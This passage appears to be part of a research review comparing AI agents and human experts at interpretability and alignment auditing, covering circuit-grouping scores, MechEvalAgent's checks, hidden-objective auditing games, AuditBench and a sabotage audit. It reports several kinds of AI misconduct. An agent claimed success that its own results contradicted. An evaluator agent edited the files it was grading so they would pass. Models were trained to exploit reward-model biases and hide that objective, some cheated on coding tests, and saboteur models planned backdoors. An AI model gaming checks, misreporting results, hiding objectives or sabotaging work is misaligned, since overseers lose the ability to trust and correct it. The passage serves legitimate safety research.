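| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The greater-than circuit is missing, probably because b is undefined when there is only one group. The check covers only attention heads, and all eight heads in that circuit belong to the same group.

Over the five tasks, the experts averaged 0.13, the agent −0.01, the one-shot labeler −0.03 and the random groupings −0.24. Both systems clearly found some structure, but the agent's lead over the labeler is tiny. The agent did better on the two indirect-object circuits and slightly worse on the other three. Scores also varied a lot between runs, by up to 0.17 for the agent on acronyms. This score does not depend on the experts' explanations, yet it also shows little benefit from the agent's extra experiments,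 so faulty answer keys alone do not explain why the two systems tied on agreement with the experts. The score measures only the grouping, so it would not detect better descriptions of individual heads.

The experts' lead over the agent is largest on entity tracking, where they score 0.17 and the agent scores −0.13. The labeler scores −0.09, and no run of the agent or the labeler scores above zero. This circuit has 61 heads, more than twice as many as any other, and sorting them probably requires knowing which heads pass information to which. The experts have no lead on colored objects. Their groups score only 0.02 there, so either the published groups aren't very coherent or the check works poorly on that circuit.

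On three of the five tasks, the agent's best run scores higher than the experts. Those groupings are more coherent by this measure, but they are the best of many attempts, so they are weak evidence of what a researcher would get from running the agent once. On acronyms, the best run is about 1.9 standard deviations above the agent's mean, if the published spread is a standard deviation. The best of 20 runs would typically be that far above the mean by chance. The labeler's best run is just as good on acronyms and slightly better on colored objects, so repeated attempts helped it too.

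Picking the best run may still be useful, because the silhouette can be computed without the experts' groups. Haklay and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings, to check whether runs with higher silhouettes also agreed more with those groups. For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, τ was 0.74, which means that of two runs, the one with the higher silhouette was also closer to the experts' groups roughly 87% of the time. It was between 0.32 and 0.51 on three other tasks, but only 0.03 on Pythia-160M, where a higher silhouette did not predict closer agreement.

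Two heads that barely affect the output will look interchangeable in this check even if they do different things, because swapping them changes almost nothing. This could make a large group of weak heads look more coherent than it is, and might be one reason the 40 value fetchers look coherent as a group when so many of them don't fit their label. The check could also miss heads in distant layers that do the same job but read their inputs in different forms, because swapping them would break both. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

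### Do agents' own results support their conclusions?

An agent whose experiment failed could still report the published conclusion from memory. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, checked for this by examining the code and data behind 30 pieces of interpretability research. An agent had produced 20 of them, of which ten were replications of published work and ten addressed open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories from human researchers.

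Their evaluator, MechEvalAgent, runs on Claude Code and works through a checklist in three parts:

1. Coherence. It compares the plan, the code, the recorded results and the written conclusions with one another.
2. Reproducibility. It runs the code, then repeats the experiment in a fresh session without access to the report, so that it can't copy the conclusions. A separate agent checks that the new results are within 5% of the old ones.
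3. Generalizability. It tests the finding on a new model or new data, with up to three attempts to find a suitable one.

The clearest failure was a replication of the indirect-object circuit, which Claude can recite. The agent reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But when the agent tested the circuit in isolation, it kept −4.2% of the full model's preference for the correct name, meaning that it leaned slightly towards the wrong name. A good circuit should keep most of that preference. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent may have drawn on memorised work, which would fit what Haklay and colleagues found. A general tendency to report success would also explain the agent's claim.

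The acronym replication had a less serious error. The agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit and the full model, but it had used only the first 20 examples and didn't say so. MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The correct figure is more favorable, so the conclusion still holds, but a reader couldn't have reproduced the 0.66 from the report. In an open-ended project on how a model handles unanswerable questions, the agent claimed to have found an important circuit, but removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

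Flat contradictions of this sort seem to be uncommon. The published failure rates for the five consistency checks average 27.3%, and four of them are 80%, 23.3%, 23.3% and 6.7%. That leaves about 3.3%, or one project in 30, for the check on whether the conclusions match the recorded results. That project must be the indirect-object replication, which failed this check. Seven projects failed the check on whether the researchers had justified their choices and conclusions, and these failures can also include claims that the results contradict, as in the unanswerable-questions project.

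A much more common fault was failing to report uncertainty. All 20 agent projects lacked error bars or significance tests for their main results, compared with four of the ten human repositories. A single number from a single run may be right, but readers can't tell how likely it is to replicate.

The human repositories also had faults. One lacked the code for two experiments described in its paper, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open. Overall, the human projects passed 78.9% of the checklist items and the agent's replications passed 75.0%. These rates don't measure the quality of the research, since a repeated block of code counts as much as a false conclusion. But they suggest that many of the agent's lapses are common in human projects too. The agent differed more from the humans in its willingness to claim success when its own results contradicted the claim.

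### Human experts and an agent as reviewers

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the project, Tan (2025) argued that the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing their work and deciding whether to trust it. Three human experts used MechEvalAgent's checklist to review the same 30 projects, so people and an agent can be compared directly as reviewers.

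The experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that they had missed. People took an average of 2.2 hours per project, from one hour for a replication to more than three for a human-written repository. MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes for the agent's projects and about an hour for the human-written ones.

Most of what the experts missed was found only by running code. The undisclosed 20 examples in the acronym project are typical, because an expert would have had to notice one line in a loop or repeat the whole calculation to find them. MechEvalAgent was also more specific than the human reviewers. For the indirect-object replication, it cited the −4.2%, while the human reviewer wrote only that the justification was insufficient. In another project, a reviewer criticised the agent for switching to a different model without explanation, but the code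 made the switch only if the first model failed to load.

Catching the 20 failures that only people found tended to require judging what a number meant. In a project on multilingual instructions, the agent reported a support value of +0.13 for a neuron as if it applied to the whole task, but a human reviewer noticed that it came from translation alone. The number was real and the code ran, so checking execution was unlikely to reveal the mistake. People were also stricter about generalization. MechEvalAgent sometimes accepted a finding as general because the early layers of another model did something broadly similar, but the experts considered that evidence too weak.

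The count of 51 is uncertain because nobody independently checked whether all of these were real failures, and some came from different readings of the checklist. For example, MechEvalAgent and the human reviewers agreed only 30 to 40% of the time on whether repeated code was redundant. MechEvalAgent also had three runs at each project, and failing an item in any run counted as a failure, while each human reviewer had one attempt. The paper's appendix gives averages that add up to 4.57 uniquely found issues per project, or about 137 in total, which is hard to reconcile with 51.

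MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time overall, and 86.4% of the time on the replications. But most items pass, so some agreement is expected by chance. Two reviewers who each passed a random 80% of the items would agree 68% of the time. The experts also rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but all three experts co-wrote the study. Only one expert reviewed each project, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed.

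When Bai and colleagues let the evaluator read the code without running it, or showed it only the final report, its agreement with the experts fell sharply, to about 45% on average. Much of the drop came from the evaluator marking projects as failing when it could no longer check them, so the comparison partly measures how an evaluator behaves when it is unsure. The result still suggests that a polished report is a poor basis for judging a circuit explanation, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

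With full access, MechEvalAgent was instead too lenient. Bai and colleagues found that it tended to avoid giving negative feedback and used ambiguities in the checklist to pass a project. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was evaluating so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. The team had to restrict the agent's access to the files and track every change.

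## How do agents and human teams compare at finding a planted objective?

Human teams did better than an agent when Anthropic asked both to find a hidden objective it had trained a language model to pursue. Three of four teams found it, while the agent did so in 13% of its runs. The rate rose to 42% when a further agent could start from the reports of earlier runs. The teams and agents worked under different conditions, and four teams are too few to give a precise success rate. But Anthropic planted the objective itself, so the correct answer is reliably known, unlike for the published circuits.

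### How Anthropic planted the objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built the model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* and gave it the objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers use its ratings to train a chatbot. The chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of helping the user.

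Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the original training, which had three stages:

1. The model read synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. The biases include a preference for chocolate in recipes, for unnecessary decimal places and for film recommendations at the end of an answer.
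2. The researchers trained the model on answers that exploit these biases, then used reinforcement learning to strengthen the behavior and teach the model to hide its objective.
3. They questioned the model in ways designed to extract a confession, and trained it not to confess.

The researchers left a few of the biases out of the second stage, and the model exploited those too, so it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. An auditor who reports that the model adds chocolate to recipes has found a behavior that the objective produces, but has not identified the objective.

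One of the 52 biases also made hiding the objective part of the objective itself. According to the documents, reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit a chatbot's behavior might come from flaws in its training, so a model that pursues high scores should deny having the objective.

### What the human teams were up against

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams detected the objective without knowing beforehand what it was. If every team had the same chance of success, this result would be compatible with a chance of anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The teams may also have differed in skill, so the result shows that people can find the objective but not how often they would.

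Asking the model directly was unlikely to work, but Marks and colleagues found two ways around its training. In the first, the model continues a text about an assistant that behaves strangely, and the text breaks off just before naming the cause. The continuation revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples. In the second, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, which revealed such information in 1.2% of samples. For a 95% chance of at least one revealing text, an auditor would need about 25 samples with the first method or 250 with the second, and would also have to notice that text among the rest.

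These methods don't work on every model with the same objective. When Sheshadri and colleagues recreated the model from an open Llama model with a somewhat different training procedure, both methods almost always failed after the third stage. One sparse autoencoder feature fired when the recreated model added country populations, decimals or film recommendations, so these habits seemed to share a cause. But the feature also fired on chemistry and technology, and an auditor who saw only a label such as "technical content" might have ignored it. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run an auditing game on this model, so they couldn't tell whether the feature would have helped a team.

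The original model had another weakness. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, a 2025 essay, Samuel Marks notes that an auditor who finds one of the synthetic documents immediately understands most of what is going on. The challenge therefore tests searching at least as much as experimenting. An auditor who can search the training data well might find the answer without experimenting on the model.

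### The agent's attempts on the same model

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an investigator agent that could chat with the model it was auditing, analyse the training data and use interpretability tools. In one session, interpretability evidence suggested that the model recommends bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model. It still had to work out why the model had habits like this.

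The agent found the objective in 13% of runs under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. Its most important tools were those for interpretability and for searching the training data by meaning. Boyer (2025), in reading-group notes on *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, adds that the agent did far worse when its interpretability tools drew on data from all stages of training. The synthetic documents were presumably harder to find among the additional data.

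Anthropic found that the agent tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. It also lost track of its work during long investigations in ways that a person wouldn't. Boyer reports that the agent often failed to look past the first page of a tool's results, a serious fault when the decisive document could be on any page.

To make up for these faults, Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent work from their findings. According to Boyer, this agent started with ten randomly chosen reports. It succeeded 42% of the time.

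| | Human teams | Single agent | Agent with earlier reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the objective | 3 of 4 | 13% | 42% |
| Starting information | Not told the objective | Not told the objective | Ten reports from single agents |
| Number of attempts | One per team | Many, each from the same starting point | Ten runs, then a further investigation |
| Preparation on this model | None | Anthropic developed the agent on it | Anthropic developed the agent on it |

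The agent has an advantage in the last row because Anthropic developed and tested it on the same model, having no other good test of this kind. Anthropic took steps to avoid overfitting, but Marks points out that a researcher who knows the objective can easily write instructions that nudge the agent towards it without meaning to. The human teams got no such help, so the real gap between people and the agent may be larger than it appears in the figures.

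Time is harder to compare. Boyer says a single run takes three to eight hours, so ten runs take 30 to 80 hours of agent time, though they can run in parallel. Comparing results per hour would require counting every human team member's hours and giving both sides the same access to the model and its training data. An agent can also start each run without knowing the answer, but people can't repeat the challenge once they've learned it. This repeatability makes agents much more useful for comparing tools, though it doesn't mean they are better at auditing.

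The results of Anthropic's other two agents aren't comparable with the human teams' search for an unknown objective, because these agents did different jobs. One built tests for behaviors that researchers had specified, and 88% of its tests worked. The other held hundreds of conversations with models and surfaced seven of ten planted behaviors, but a person had to review the many conversations it flagged.

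### What pooling ten runs can achieve

If each run finds the objective with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs finds it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.13, this gives:

| Runs | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 4 | 43% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 22 | 95% |

By this formula, ten runs match the human teams' success rate of three out of four. But the agent that worked from ten reports succeeded only 42% of the time, about what the formula gives for four runs. The formula counts a set of reports as a success if any one of them is right, even if nobody can tell which one.

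Ten runs contain 1.3 right answers on average. About 25% of the time, none of the ten is right. About 37% of the time, exactly one is right, and an auditor has to recognise it among nine wrong ones. Choosing a report at random would succeed 13% of the time, the same as a single run, and more than half of the ten would be right less than 0.1% of the time. Looking for two reports that agree would work better, but agents that fixate on the same early idea can agree on a wrong answer.

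The additional agent that read the reports did much better than choosing at random, probably because it could test what it read. Marks argues that forming the right hypothesis is most of the work in an audit and that testing it is comparatively easy. The 42% may also include new discoveries, because the agent kept investigating after reading the reports. The gap between 42% and 75% is therefore only a rough guide to how often the agent failed to recognise a right answer. Pooling works best with a check that doesn't require knowing the answer, such as the silhouette score for groupings of circuit components.

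### Fifty-six models instead of one

AuditBench tests agents on far more targets. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behavior using either example conversations or synthetic documents describing it, and trained the model not to confess in one of two ways, which produced four models per behavior.

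The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and could write 25,000 tokens before giving its answer. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. In each condition, the researchers ran it 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs. The table gives the success rate in selected conditions.

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
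| Reports of 50 earlier conversations | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |

Prefilling means supplying the first words of the target's reply. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message, and in text completion, it continues ordinary text outside the chat format. These methods didn't help when the agent had to write its own prompts, but they helped a lot when a second model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results at once.

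The agent's choice of experiments was a weak point. In two-thirds of the runs where it had text completion, it never used it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway. GPT-4 had a similar problem in FIND, where it tried too few kinds of words to find narrow concepts.

The scoring was generous because the agent could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behavior. If exactly one guess was right in each successful run and an auditor had to pick one at random, the 35.5% success rate would fall to about 3.6%. Ranking the guesses sensibly would do better, but the published rate doesn't measure whether the agent could identify the correct guess.

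The formula for repeated runs is also misleading here, because it applies to runs on a single target, while p = 0.355 is an average over targets, some much easier to find than others. With chat alone, the agent found the animal welfare behavior in 60 of 64 runs, and on one model it found opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. The formula gives ten runs a 99% chance of at least one success. But in the extreme case, where an agent always finds 35.5% of the targets and never finds the others, ten runs would find no more targets than one run would.

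### When fixed evidence helped, and when it got in the way

AuditBench also tests agents that start with evidence they didn't choose. For some interpretability tools, the researchers ran each target on 50 general prompts and collected the results in advance. The agent could, for example, read which sparse-autoencoder features were active and then question the target about them.

Feature labels helped most on a model that opposes AI regulation. The agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 when it also had feature labels. The labels pointed to AI governance and regulation, so the agent asked about AI policy until it noticed the bias. With an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, the agent succeeded in 14 runs. It succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that use a helper model and don't look inside the target.

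In other cases, the agent had a good clue and still missed the behavior. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Their active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for this kind of cheating.

Giving the agent evidence collected in advance could also lead it to run fewer useful experiments of its own. In one condition, the agent received reports from Petri, an automated system that had already held many conversations with the target. The reports helped the agent detect that a target defers to users even when they are wrong. It succeeded in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But the reports reduced its success on the animal welfare behavior from 60 runs to 37. In runs where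 the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it followed up Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave each tool's output to a judge model and asked whether it contained enough information to identify the planted behavior. Tools that passed this test often failed to improve the agent's results, which they call a gap between tools and agents. But the judge already knew the behavior, and recognising a clue to a known behavior is much easier than guessing the behavior from the clue. A one-shot labeler would have to read the same output and name the behavior without help. Comparing its success rate with that of an agent that could also question the target would measure how much interaction adds.

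### How much depends on the way researchers plant a behavior

The target model's training affected the results as much as the agent's tools did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which were trained on synthetic documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest models, which were trained on transcripts and had the stronger training against confessing.

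Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group. They made little difference on transcript-trained models with the weaker training, and lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on both groups with the stronger training. Testing only the easiest group would have made these tools look helpful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes a similar view of current tools and says activation oracles in particular haven't given agents clear gains.

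Anthropic's original model had also learned from synthetic documents, so the agent's 13% might not apply to a model that acquired its objective in another way. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the broader concern that tools may help agents find planted behaviors but not behaviors that arise naturally. Narrow training can leave traces in a model's activations that are unusually easy to read. But a behavior that developers didn't try to hide might be easier to find through ordinary conversation.

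*How to train your model organism* (2026) further studies different ways of planting behaviors. Like AuditBench's judge, the judge model for activation oracles is given the planted behavior. It rates how relevant the oracle's description is to that behavior.

### One person and an agent against three saboteurs

AuditBench has no human auditors, but Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a person and an agent working together in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two benign versions as controls. They did not train the saboteurs to hide the sabotage from an audit.

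Anthropic's version of Petri first produced about 2,100 transcripts from around 700 different instructions. Sam Bowman, a researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, which independent random guesses would do one time in 32. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

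The agent's summary reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had collected clear evidence against the other two, and it almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts. But that evidence was lost when the agent summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other kinds of bad behavior. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behavior.

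The person's main contribution was therefore to recognise important evidence the agent had already found. In the original challenge, the agent that worked from ten reports may also have failed to recognise important evidence, since the reports should have contained the answer more often than the agent found it. Better summaries might remove much of the need for a person. Treutlein and colleagues also say that the agent would have caught all three saboteurs by itself if the benign models had behaved as well as the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

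This was one audit by one person, who also co-wrote the study. Nobody audited the models without the agent's transcripts, so the result doesn't show whether a person alone would have beaten the agent alone. The researchers also found evidence that Bowman had missed even with the transcripts. When given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", one saboteur continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.
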